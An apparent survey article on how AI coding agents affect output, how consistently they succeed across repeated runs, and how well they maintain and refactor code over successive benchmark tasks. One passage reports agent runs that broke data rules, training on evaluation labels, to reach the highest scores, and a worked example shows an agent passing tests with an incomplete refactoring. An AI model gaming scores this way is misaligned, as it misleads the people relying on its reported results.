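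Reverts don't depend on the reviewer in the same way, but somebody still has to notice a fault and choose to cancel the change instead of repairing it. The number of pull requests that fix bugs grew by a factor of 2.6, faster than the number of pull requests overall. The researchers had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they could not tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in that repository than a new feature, which the researchers regard as only suggestive. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but leave open whether the code became harder to maintain.

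*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others in open-source AI projects at 224 organisations, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the figures by contributor removes the gap, which suggests that a few prolific users of AI account for it. Data from He and colleagues fit this explanation, since AI-written changes were no less likely to get a human review than other changes by the same author in the same month. How much a person submits seems to matter more than whether AI wrote it.

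### How much of the increase came from AI

The company's records show the doubling, but AI may not have caused all of it. Developers chose when to start using the tools, and the early adopters were already unusually productive. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output with their own earlier output, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose use of AI had not changed. This method, called difference-in-differences, gives the effect of AI only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Output was flat in the months before adoption, which supports that assumption but does not prove it.

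Their main estimate is that, at April 2026 levels of use, AI multiplied a developer's pull requests by about 1.46. The size of the estimated effect depends on the method. In their simplest model, starting to use AI raised output by 42% on average. With two methods designed for people who adopt at different times, the increase is about 14% or 18%, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods attribute too much of the steep rise in early 2026 to the passage of time rather than to AI. All their estimates are positive, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain.

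The gain was also larger in repositories created since 2022 (44%) than in older ones (12%), where it could be due to chance. The setting was favourable, with unlimited budgets for AI tools, and the researchers treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry. Their count of pull requests also does not measure the value of the added code, or how much of each change came from the agent rather than the developer.

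### From written code to released software

A merged change still has to be released before it reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked both the code that more than 100,000 GitHub developers wrote and the releases they published. They distinguish three kinds of tool: autocomplete that suggests code as a developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until a task is done. The table gives their estimates of the combined effect of adopting all three.

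| Measure of output | Estimated multiple after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Repositories worked in | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rise by 180%, but releases rise by only 30%. Autocomplete alone accounts for a rise of about 40% in commits and 10% in releases, so agents are not responsible for all of the increase.

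Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to weak links in production. Each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing a pull request or preparing a launch. If people do no more of this work than before, extra code piles up. How much piles up depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low.

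As an example with invented weights, let X be the amount of code and H the human effort at one stage, both starting at 1 and weighted equally. With an elasticity of 0.25, the standard formula for the stage's output is (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. Further gains have to come from the human part of the work, whether people do more of it or AI takes over some of it.

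Some of the decline down the table would appear even if every change were useful and reached its users promptly, so the table does not show that most of the extra code was wasted. A release bundles many changes, and a project that publishes one every month may keep that schedule while putting twice as much in each. Lines of code can also overstate how much was done, because a model can write forty lines where ten would do.

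As in the company study, nobody assigned the tools at random. Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, before AI use was so common. This avoids comparing adopters with people whose AI use went undetected, but anything else that changed on GitHub during that year could affect the result. As a check, the researchers applied the same method to coding tools without AI, and they found no difference in trend between adopters and their matches before adoption. Their data come mainly from public repositories and largely miss software that companies write for their own use, so they do not show whether a company like the one He and colleagues studied also released more.

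Demirer and colleagues examined whether people used the additional software on four marketplaces: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply on the App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

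## Does the same agent succeed again on the same task?

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus note in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) that most researchers run an agent once on each benchmark task and report the share it solved. A single success doesn't show whether the agent can solve the task reliably or got lucky. The difference matters to a developer who plans to give the agent similar work every week.

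### Counting successes over several attempts

Three measures describe how an agent does over repeated attempts. The chance that a single attempt succeeds is pass@1. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed is pass^k. To estimate them, researchers run the agent m times on a task, count c successes, and work out what would happen if they picked k of those m attempts at random. Let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b things from a. Of the C(m, k) possible selections, C(m−c, k) contain only failures and C(c, k) contain only successes. For one task, therefore:

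- pass@k = 1 − C(m−c, k) / C(m, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

The figure for a benchmark is the average over its tasks. When k is 1, both formulas reduce to c/m.

Suppose two agents each attempt the same three tasks ten times. Agent A solves one task all ten times, another five times and the third never. Agent B solves each task five times.

| | Successes out of ten | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
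|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10, 5, 0 | 50% | 64% | 36% |
| Agent B | 5, 5, 5 | 50% | 92% | 8% |

For a task solved five times out of ten, the chance that three attempts picked at random all succeeded is 5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8, or about 8%. Agent B gets this figure on every task, while Agent A's pass^3 is the average of 100%, 8% and 0%. (The result is lower than 0.5³, or 12.5%, because each success picked leaves fewer to pick. If an agent's true chance is 50%, the estimates average 12.5% over many sets of ten attempts.)

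The two agents look equally good on pass@1. A developer who learns which task Agent A always solves can rely on it for that kind of work. Agent B may be more useful to someone who can run it three times and recognise a correct result, but a high pass@3 is of little use to someone who can't tell which result is correct. Pass^k is more relevant when nobody checks the agent's work.

### Sixty thousand attempts at one benchmark

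Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two harnesses on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, varying the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses the next word or part of a word. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, the model Qwen3-32B in the harness R2E-Gym solved 23.9% of the tasks on average, but a researcher who ran it only once could have reported anything from 21.4% to 26.4%.

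Repeated runs differed about as much at temperature zero as before, even though a model should then always choose the most probable token and produce identical runs. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym scored between 19.8% and 25.2%. One cause is rounding in the model's arithmetic, which can vary with the hardware and with how a server groups requests. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks. Temperature zero can also make an agent worse. In the harness nano-agent, it cut the average score of DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding, from 31.4% to 20.4%.

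Once two runs differ by a single token, the model continues each from a different text. Half the pairs of DeepSWE-preview runs in nano-agent had diverged by the fifth token at the usual temperature, and by the 56th at temperature zero. In one Django task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero shared their first 93 tokens. The model then wrote in the first run that it would search for a particular class, and in the second that it would check the source code. In the first run, it searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task. A small early difference can change the result, but often it doesn't, since runs diverged early on nearly all tasks, including the many that an agent solved every time.

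Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs it takes to tell two agents apart. With typical variation, two runs of each agent are enough to detect a true difference of 5 points, but a difference of 2 points requires about nine runs each and a difference of 1 point requires 36, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Chance alone can therefore produce a 2-point lead when each agent is run once, even if every task in the benchmark is sound.

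### A steady average can hide unsteady results

A range of 2 to 6 points between runs can accompany much larger variation on individual tasks, because a benchmark score averages hundreds of results and most of the variation cancels out. If an agent had exactly a 50% chance of solving each of 500 tasks, about two-thirds of its runs would score within 2.2 points of 50%. The score would look stable, though nobody could predict the result on any particular task.

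The results on individual tasks were much less steady. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. This means that in five attempts it would solve about 16% of the tasks every time, 37% sometimes and 47% never. All three models in this study were weaker than today's leading ones, but tests of stronger models also show large differences between attempts.

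*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent based on the model GLM-5.1 on 16 Java programming scenarios, each with a neutral simulated user and again with an irritable one, and ran each of these 32 cases five times. The agent passed the automated checks every time in 15 cases, never passed in one, and had mixed results in the other 16. It therefore passed at least once in 97% of cases (pass@5) but every time in only 47% (pass^5). Its overall quality score, which combines the checks with five ratings by a language model, varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100. The researchers chose GLM-5.1 because it was strong enough to finish many scenarios but inconsistent enough to reveal variation, so other agents may not have mixed results in half of all cases.

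Researchers at Scale AI ran each agent three times on the 284 tasks of SWE Atlas, which involve answering questions about a codebase, writing tests and refactoring. Scores were two to three times higher when an agent had to succeed in at least one of the three runs (pass@3) than when it had to succeed in all three (pass^3). GPT-5.4 in Codex, the agent with the highest average, had a single-run success rate (pass@1) of 43.5% and a pass^3 of 29.2%.

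Some of this drop could come from the grading, because a language model judges part of each result. To check its consistency, the researchers had it grade 30 answers to codebase questions five times each. It gave the same verdict all five times on 99.2% of the criteria. An answer has to meet about ten criteria on average, so the model's verdict would vary on at least one of them in about 8% of answers. This inconsistency probably accounts for only a small part of the drop.

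### Fifty-two runs of one job

A team that wants an agent for one job cares less about its average over many tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) therefore repeated a single machine-learning job many times. The agent received a working program that predicts whether a flight will leave late, and had to improve the predictions. They scored the result by AUC on a million flights the agent never saw. AUC is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1. The original program scored 0.715. The main experiment ran each of the six combinations of three harnesses and two models 52 times.

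Every run that followed the task's rules improved on the original program, but by very different amounts. The average scores of the six combinations of model and harness differed by at most 0.0095, while the typical standard deviation among runs of a single combination was 0.0107, so chance mattered at least as much as the choice of agent. When the researchers compared three runs of one combination with three of another that used the same model, the one with the lower overall average did better in 28% to 44% of the possible draws. They estimated that telling the harnesses apart reliably would have taken 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model.

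In a further experiment, replacing GLM-5.3 Flash with the larger GLM-5.3 raised the average AUC by 0.0091, far more than chance would explain over nearly 300 runs. But a team that ran each model once would have had a 28% chance of seeing the smaller one score higher. At list prices, the larger model cost about 15 times as much.

Ten of the 312 runs in the main experiment broke the data rules. In five, the agent trained the program on labelled flights reserved for evaluation. In the other five, the program used information from the whole batch of flights it was scoring. The ten included the seven highest scores, so a team that kept the best of many results would probably pick one that broke the rules. With such runs excluded, keeping the best of three attempts raised the median AUC by 0.0081 over a single attempt. Three attempts are therefore enough to improve the program, but far too few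 to establish which agent is better.

These numbers come from one job with an open-ended score, and the variation may differ for a bug fix that either works or doesn't. The improvements were also partly specific to the year of the data. On flights from the following year, the programs from runs that obeyed the rules kept only about a third of their gain, and 33 of 446 did worse than the original. The variation within each combination was still larger than the differences between the combinations' averages.

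### The same model in different harnesses

A test of whether the same agent succeeds again must use the same harness as well as the same model. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that published comparisons often credit the model for a score that the whole system produced. Their main evidence is the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, where the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 across nine harnesses ranged from 58.0% in Claude Code to 79.8% in ForgeCode. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from other parts of the system, such as the instructions, tools, error handling and limits on computation per answer.

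The researchers work at Tessl, which has built its own harness, and the makers of a harness can tune it to a public benchmark. But Bjarnason and colleagues found an even larger difference between harnesses, with Devstral-2 solving 63.5% of tasks in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym. In contrast, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite HarnessTax, a study that paired seven models with Claude Code, Codex and a harness called pi. It found that the harness affected cost far more than success, though on samples of only 30 tasks. The effect of the harness evidently depends on which harnesses and tasks one compares.

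The best harness for one model may not be the best for another. Podivilov and colleagues found that the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 had a higher quality score in Claude Code (63.6) than in their own harness (58.2). The larger Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher in their harness (81.5) than in Claude Code (76.2).

A harness may also raise the average score without making the agent more dependable. Scale AI ran GPT-5.4 in Codex and in a minimal harness that only lets the model run commands. Pass@1 was 43.5% in Codex and 38.0% in the minimal harness, but pass^3 was almost the same, at 29.2% and 28.9%. Each pass@1 has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the pattern may be due to chance. If it isn't, Codex mainly helped with tasks the model could already solve some of the time.

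Gorinova and colleagues want every leaderboard entry to name the model, the harness version, the test environment and the dataset version. They also want at least one test that changes something other than the model and keeps the rest fixed. This would make results easier to interpret, but it wouldn't guarantee that anyone could run the same agent again. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the version of each harness and the name of each model, but the companies hosting the models could still change the software behind those names.

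### Are stronger models more consistent?

Dividing pass^3 by pass@1 gives the chance that two more attempts at a task will succeed if one does. The table shows this chance for five of the agents on SWE Atlas.

| Model and harness | pass@1 | pass^3 | Chance of two more successes after one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 43.5% | 29.2% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 41.9% | 29.2% | 70% |
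| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 31.6% | 14.4% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 25.2% | 13.9% | 55% |
| MiniMax M2.5 in the minimal harness | 15.2% | 6.0% | 39% |

The two strongest agents are also the most likely to repeat a success, but below them consistency follows strength less closely. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, after solving a task once, Devstral-2 in nano-agent had a 77% chance of four more successes, compared with 45% for the weaker DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym. But Devstral-2 was much less consistent in R2E-Gym, where it solved only about 35% of the tasks. At temperature zero, allowing five attempts instead of one raised its success rate there by 24.9 points, more than for any other combination. Consistency therefore seems to depend on how well the agent handles the given tasks, not just on the model.

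An agent that solves nearly every task also can't vary much from one attempt to the next. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Roy Dipta, 2026) tested agents on tasks in simulated apps, such as changing a password in a payment app, with and without everyday complications. For instance, an acquaintance might contradict the user's instructions, or an error message might leave it unclear whether a payment had gone through. With all the complications present, Claude Fable 5.1's success rate fell from 96.6% to 56.0%. The strongest models also became less consistent, and retrying did not make up for the loss. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 93% of tasks in a single attempt without the complications, but on only 44% with them, even when it had four attempts. These weren't coding tasks, but the results suggest that strong models may be less consistent in messier conditions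 than on a tidy benchmark.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency separately from success. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the agent's consistency score for that task is (2p − 1)². The score is 1 when all attempts succeed or all fail, and 0 when half succeed. Averaged over the three tasks in the earlier example, Agent A would score 0.67 and Agent B would score 0. The researchers tested 15 models released over about two years on two benchmarks that are not specific to coding. Success rates had improved much more than overall reliability, which combines consistency with how well agents cope with changed conditions and predict their own failures. The researchers say that consistency and the prediction of failures most need work.

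An agent that always fails gets a perfect score on this consistency measure, so the score means little without the success rate. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) examined 8,000 runs on questions that were also not about coding. Agents that took similar steps each time were generally more likely to be right. On the hardest questions, however, agents behaved consistently in 61 cases, and their answers were marked wrong in 52 of them. The study classifies about 70% of those 52 as genuine errors. A developer who runs an agent twice and gets the same patch still has to check whether the patch is right.

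### Twenty changes in a row

Software projects need many changes, so an agent with a high success rate on each one can still be likely to fail at least once. If an agent succeeds on 95% of changes and its failures are independent, the chance of twenty successes in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For a 90% chance of twenty in a row, it would have to succeed on about 99.5% of changes. The chance of an unbroken run matters most when nobody checks the work between changes. A developer who checks each change would have to repair only one in twenty on average.

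However, failures are probably not independent. If they are concentrated in certain kinds of work, long runs of successes are more common than this calculation suggests. As an extreme example, suppose an agent always succeeds in 19 projects out of 20 and always fails in the other. Its average success rate is 95%, and a developer working on a randomly chosen project also has a 95% chance of seeing twenty successes in a row. DeepSWE-preview's results show a milder form of this. With the same 34.4% chance of success on every task, it would have solved only about 0.5% of tasks in all five attempts, but its pass^5 was 15.5%.

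One failure can also cause others. Web-Bench, a benchmark of 50 web projects, divides each project into 20 tasks that build on one another, and an agent that fails a task twice cannot attempt the rest. Under this rule, an agent with a constant 95% chance of completing each task would finish about 12 of the 20 on average, or 61%. *WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) reports that an agent using GLM-5 completed 44.5% of all the tasks. A constant chance of about 91% per task would produce the same score. The later tasks are harder, so the actual chance wasn't constant, but the agent must have completed most of the tasks it was allowed to attempt.

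Developers normally continue a project after one failed change. But a change that passes its tests can still make the code harder to work with, which lowers the chance that the next change will succeed.

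## Can agents keep a codebase fit for further change?

SWE-bench gives an agent one request, grades the result and discards the code. Nobody has to build on that code, so an agent that makes the next feature awkward to add gets the same score as one that chooses a good design. In a real project, someone has to add that feature, and a poor design makes the work harder.

The quickest way to write a program that searches Python files for a piece of text is to hard-code the file ending `.py` in the code that walks through the folders. If the user then asks for JavaScript and C++ as well, the agent has to restructure that code before adding them, whereas a program that kept its languages in a list might need only two new entries. Tests of the original Python search can't distinguish the two designs, because both give the right results.

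### An agent that inherits its own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) includes this search program among 20 problems that require successive changes to a program. Each problem has three to eight stages, called checkpoints, and there are 93 in total. The agent writes a program from scratch at the first checkpoint. At each later one, it receives a new specification and its folder from the previous checkpoint, but not the earlier conversation. The search program first has to handle JavaScript and C++, then patterns that match code structure, then automatic corrections, and finally three more languages.

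The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, such as the commands it accepts and the output it prints, so the agent has to choose the internal structure. At each checkpoint, hidden tests check the new features and any from earlier checkpoints. A checkpoint counts as solved under the strict rule only if every test passes.

The best of 11 models, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 16 of the 93 checkpoints, or 17.2%. No agent solved every checkpoint in any problem. The agents' average solve rate on the final checkpoints was 0.5%.

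The strict rule alone could produce the apparent collapse in that last figure. To pass the final checkpoint, a program must also pass the tests from all the earlier ones. Suppose an agent always has a 20% chance of passing a checkpoint's new tests, which is close to what the better models achieved. Its chance of passing all four checkpoints is then 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, even if the code never becomes harder to extend.

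Opus 4.6 failed some of the new tests at most checkpoints, so broken old features were not the main problem either. At 43 checkpoints it failed at least one of the core tests, which cover behaviour that the specification states or shows. At another 30 it passed the core tests but failed some of the other new ones, which cover error handling and details that the agent had to infer. It passed all the new tests at 20 checkpoints, and failed an older test at only four of those. Orlanski and colleagues withheld the details to see whether agents think of edge cases, but some of the tests may resemble the ones that OpenAI's reviewers rejected for checking unstated requirements.

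Following a single problem from start to finish gives more direct evidence that design matters. Seven agents passed every test at the first two checkpoints of the search program, but some had written code that could accommodate new kinds of search rule, while others had hard-coded the first kinds. At the third checkpoint, Opus 4.6 passed 40 of 44 tests. GPT-5.2 Codex and GPT-5.3 Spark each passed 23, and their failures grew from 21 to 40 by the fifth checkpoint. These two models were also among the weaker ones overall, so their designs may not be the only reason they failed more tests.

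A cleaner test would give the same agent the same request twice, once on sound code and once on code it had written earlier. Orlanski and colleagues cite EvoClaw, a benchmark that comes close to this. Agents passed 80% of its steps when they did each in isolation and 38% when they had to continue from their own earlier work. The drop reflects features that were already broken as well as code that was hard to extend, and an agent may also build on an earlier error it has not noticed.

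### Counting branches and wasted lines

SlopCodeBench also measures the code itself at every checkpoint. One measure, structural erosion, tracks whether the program's decisions pile up in a few large functions. It relies on cyclomatic complexity (CC), which is one plus the number of points where a function can branch, such as an "if". The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated. Orlanski and colleagues wrote 137 search patterns to find wasteful code and used a separate check for copied passages. With SLOC standing for a function's lines of source code, the formulas are:

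- mass of a function = CC × √SLOC
- erosion = mass of all functions with CC above 10 / mass of all functions
- verbosity = lines that are wasteful, duplicated or both / all lines

Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 19 and 100 lines, and five functions with a CC of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 19 × √100 = 190, and the small ones have a mass of 4 × √25 = 20 each, so erosion is 190/290, or 0.66. If the program has 350 lines, of which 60 are wasteful and 30 are duplicated, including 10 that are both, its verbosity is (60 + 30 − 10)/350, or 0.23.

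Erosion rose in 80% of the agents' runs, and verbosity in 89.8%. In one extreme case, Opus 4.6 wrote a program for evaluating electronic circuits. Its main function grew from 84 lines to 1,099 over eight checkpoints, and the function's CC rose from 29 to 285. The function handled nine commands, and for each one the agent repeated the code that reads the user's options. In a blog post from early 2026, Orlanski describes Opus 4.6 as copying and sprawling, and GPT-5.3 Codex as adding too many layers of abstraction.

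The researchers also measured 48 Python projects maintained by people. Erosion averaged 0.31 in these projects, compared with 0.68 in the agents' programs, and verbosity averaged 0.15, compared with 0.33. They then followed 20 of the projects through their history. Erosion increased in 55% of these projects and in 79% of the agents' runs, while verbosity grew by a median of 25% in the projects and 43% in the runs. By these figures, more than half of the human projects also got worse, though more slowly than the agents' programs, even though the paper's abstract says that human code "stays flat".

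Orlanski and colleagues point out that the projects are not a matched baseline, since they differ from the agents' programs in purpose, age and how they were developed. The difference in age probably matters a good deal, because an agent's program may double in size at a single checkpoint, which a mature library is unlikely to do between two commits. It would be much fairer to compare the agents with people building the same 20 programs from the same specifications.

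### Is slop a matter of taste?

Any list of wasteful patterns reflects somebody's preferences. The SlopCodeBench list includes storing a value in a variable that the program uses only once, for instance, which some people do because the variable's name explains the value. The researchers also wrote the patterns to capture waste typical of agents, so the patterns are likely to match agents' code more often than other code. They matched 32% of lines in the agents' programs and 11% in the human projects. The share of duplicated lines, which doesn't depend on the list, was much closer, at 8% and 6%. Most of the difference in verbosity therefore depends on accepting the researchers' list.

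The erosion score is also partly arbitrary, because it counts only functions with a CC above 10. If someone split the large function in the example into two functions with nine branching points each, both would have a CC of 10 and the program's erosion would drop from 0.66 to zero, though the code might be no easier to follow.

A measure of code quality is more trustworthy if it predicts later problems. Orlanski and colleagues correlated each measure with results at the next checkpoint, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Erosion had almost no correlation with the pass rate (−0.018) and a correlation of 0.167 with the cost of the next change. The number of lines correlated more strongly with both (−0.212 and 0.502). Erosion's correlation with the pass rate stayed weak when the researchers varied its threshold and the weight it gives to length.

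They also tested prompts that told GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex to avoid verbose code, needless safeguards and unnecessary abstractions. This cut the verbosity of the first version by about a third for both models, and GPT-5.4's programs had lower erosion on all 20 problems. But the code then deteriorated as fast as it did without these instructions. Pass rates did not improve consistently, and GPT-5.4 cost 48% more to run.

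The researchers conclude that better instructions make agents' code cleaner at the start but don't stop it from getting worse. The result also counts against their measures of code quality, because agents were no more successful at extending code that scored as much cleaner. Over a handful of changes, neither measure helps much in predicting whether the next one will work. The measures may matter more over dozens of changes, or when a person has to read the code. METR's maintainers rejected many working patches for their quality alone, so maintainers do care about something like what these measures are meant to capture.

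### What newer models have changed

The SlopCodeBench paper tested models from late 2025 and early 2026. The benchmark has since grown to 36 problems with 196 checkpoints, and as of November 2026, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page lists results for newer models. These scores are not comparable with those in the paper because the problems have changed. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 17.2% in the paper but solves 9.7% of the larger set.

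| Model and effort setting | All tests, old and new | New tests only | Core tests | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, high | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.745 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.494 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.467 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.700 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.495 |
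| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.559 |

On the same problems, the best strict score has risen from 11.2% for GPT-5.3 Codex, released at about the same time as Opus 4.6, to 16.3% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra still fails at least one test at about five out of six checkpoints. The leaderboard has no separate rate for final checkpoints, so it doesn't show whether any agent now completes a whole problem. It also omits the most recent releases, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

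Erosion is lower for several of the newer models, though still above the average of 0.31 for the human projects. Cleaner code again did not coincide with more passed tests. At the extra-high effort setting, Opus 5.5 wrote code with much less erosion than at medium, but it passed slightly fewer checkpoints and cost about four times as much. Small differences in erosion mean little, because three entries for GPT-5.4 with the same harness version and effort setting range from 0.28 to 0.51, perhaps because the prompts differed.

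Snorkel AI also publishes verbosity scores, but they do not fit its own definition. Verbosity includes every line that the patterns flag, so it cannot be lower than the share of flagged lines. Yet for GPT-6 Astra at the extra-high setting, Snorkel AI reports a verbosity of 0.158 and 82.6% of lines flagged.

### Ten requests to one web application

*EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) tests successive changes to web applications from the point of view of users, who can see whether a feature works but rarely look at the code. Each of its 32 applications has ten requests, worded as a user would word them, that do not say how to implement anything. The agent builds the application from the first request and extends it with each of the other nine. Unlike in SlopCodeBench, the agent keeps the earlier conversation.

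After each request, a second AI agent runs short tests on the application in a browser. Each follow-up request has five tests. Three check the new feature, one checks that it works with an earlier feature, and one repeats a test from an earlier request. Each test earns 0, ½ or 1 point, and the request's accuracy is the average.

The main score, called Grade, takes account of users who give up. A user with tolerance t stops after the first request with an accuracy below t, and all later requests then earn nothing. Nukrai and colleagues average the result over every tolerance from 0 to 1. If a₁ to a₁₀ are the accuracies of the ten requests, their definition simplifies to:

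Grade = 1/10 × [a₁ + a₂ × a₁ + a₃ × min(a₁, a₂) + … + a₁₀ × min(a₁, …, a₉)]

Each request after the first is weighted by the lowest score before it. An agent that scores 0.9 on every request has a Grade of 0.82. If it scores 0.5 on the second request and 0.9 on the others, its average accuracy is 0.86, but its Grade falls to 0.50.

Of 14 models, Claude Fable 5 had the highest Grade at 0.694, but Kimi K3 was so close at 0.684 that the researchers do not rank one above the other. Averaged over all tolerances, Fable 5 satisfied the user for the first 7.3 of the ten requests. It failed only 8.4% of the tests outright. This is compatible with the much worse results on SlopCodeBench because EvoWeb gives partial credit, whereas a SlopCodeBench agent fails the whole checkpoint if it fails a single test.

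Across eight models, the average Grade was lowest on features that had to work together, at 0.51, compared with 0.55 on the new features and 0.58 on the repeated tests. Among the last three requests, accuracy was lower on those that relied on more of the earlier features. Applications also crashed more often as the requests went on, although they nearly always still built.

A common failure of Claude Haiku 4.5 shows how a design can cause this. The agent often gave each page of the application its own copy of the data. Each page worked when the agent added it, but data entered on one page was missing from later pages. Because EvoWeb tests the application in a browser and doesn't examine the code, it can detect such a fault only once a request connects the two pages, and it can't tell whether a failure came from poor structure or a harder request. The single repeated test per request also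 covers only a sample of the older features, and it may fail because the feature never worked.

### A refactoring that leaves the duplication in place

Developers repair poorly structured code by refactoring it, which means reorganising it without changing its behaviour. Agents that build large systems on their own would need to refactor regularly. *CODETASTE* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments. In one, agents building a web browser made quick progress and then stalled, unable to extend the code they had written. In the other, agents produced a working 100,000-line C compiler that could compile the Linux kernel, but its code was rigid and inefficient.

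Tests are a poor guide to whether a refactoring has succeeded, because a well-tested program already passes them before anyone touches it. An agent that changes nothing passes them as well. Suppose a library charges 20 cents for each day a book is overdue, up to a maximum of €5. The program calculates the fine, in cents, in three places:

```python
def desk_charge(days):
    return min(days * 20, 500)

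def reminder(days):
    return f"You owe {min(days * 20, 500)} cents"

def monthly_total(loans):
    return sum(min(days * 20, 500) for days in loans)
```

Someone asks an agent to put the rule in one function and use it everywhere. The agent makes these changes:

```python
def overdue_fine(days):
    return min(days * 20, 500)

def desk_charge(days):
    return overdue_fine(days)
```

The agent leaves `reminder` and `monthly_total` alone, and adds a test that the new function returns 500 for a book that is 30 days late. All the tests pass, but the program still contains three copies of the rule because the agent only moved one. When the library later raises the maximum to €8, a developer changes `overdue_fine` and assumes the job is done. Someone who returns a book 30 days late then gets a reminder for €5 but pays €6 at the desk.

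An evaluation of a refactoring therefore has to check whether the program's behaviour stayed the same, whether the agent made the structural change that the request described, and, if the request didn't describe one, whether the agent could see what needed changing. In the library example, the behaviour stayed the same but the agent didn't make the requested change. The third check doesn't apply because the user had already found the duplication.

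### Detailed instructions and a 38-character hint

Thillen and colleagues try to answer all three questions with CodeTaste, a benchmark of 100 large refactorings that developers carried out in 87 open-source repositories. It checks behaviour with each project's own tests, about 1,640 per task on average. These tests don't check structure, so the researchers added rules that search for code patterns that should have been removed or added. In the library program, a rule could look for the formula `min(days * 20, 500)` outside `overdue_fine`. It would find two matches and catch the omission.

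An AI agent wrote these rules from the old code and a description of the refactoring, without seeing the developers' changes. The researchers kept a rule against an old pattern only if it matched the original code but not the developers' version, and they applied the reverse condition to rules for new patterns. The final alignment score combines the test results with how closely the patch follows the rules.

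With detailed instructions, averaging about 1,900 characters, the best agent reached an alignment score of 69.6%. When agents received only a general area to improve, described in 38 characters on average, and worked directly from that hint, the highest score was 7.9%, from GPT-5.2. Results improved when agents proposed a refactoring before implementing one. The score rose to at most 20.6% when the researchers picked the proposal closest to what the developers had done, which requires already knowing the developers' change.

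The low scores do not prove that agents rarely notice bad code, because a 38-character hint leaves room for many sensible refactorings. An agent, or a second developer, could choose a different refactoring from the original developers and score badly even if it was just as good. But the researchers' case studies suggest that differences in judgement do not fully explain the scores, because agents tended to take shortcuts and make minimal changes unless told to plan.

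CodeTaste thus relies on the original developers' taste rather than the researchers'. Since developers also make arbitrary choices, such as the name of a new function, the researchers had a language model remove rules that enforced them. On a small sample, its decisions matched a human expert's 80% of the time, so it probably left in some arbitrary rules and removed some useful ones. A rule can also miss duplicated code that is written differently. If the agent had rewritten one copy of the fine as `500 if days > 25 else days * 20`, a search for the original formula would not find it. The tests can likewise miss changes in behaviour, because a repository could enter the benchmark even if only 30% of its tests passed at the start.

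### What tests can show about a large refactoring

*SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) grades refactoring with tests alone. Its 170 tasks, in seven programming languages, change 11.5 source files on average, whereas 86% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified change only one file. In one ProMax task, the agent must move NASA's flight software F Prime from one central file of definitions to a new one. The developers changed 244 files to do this.

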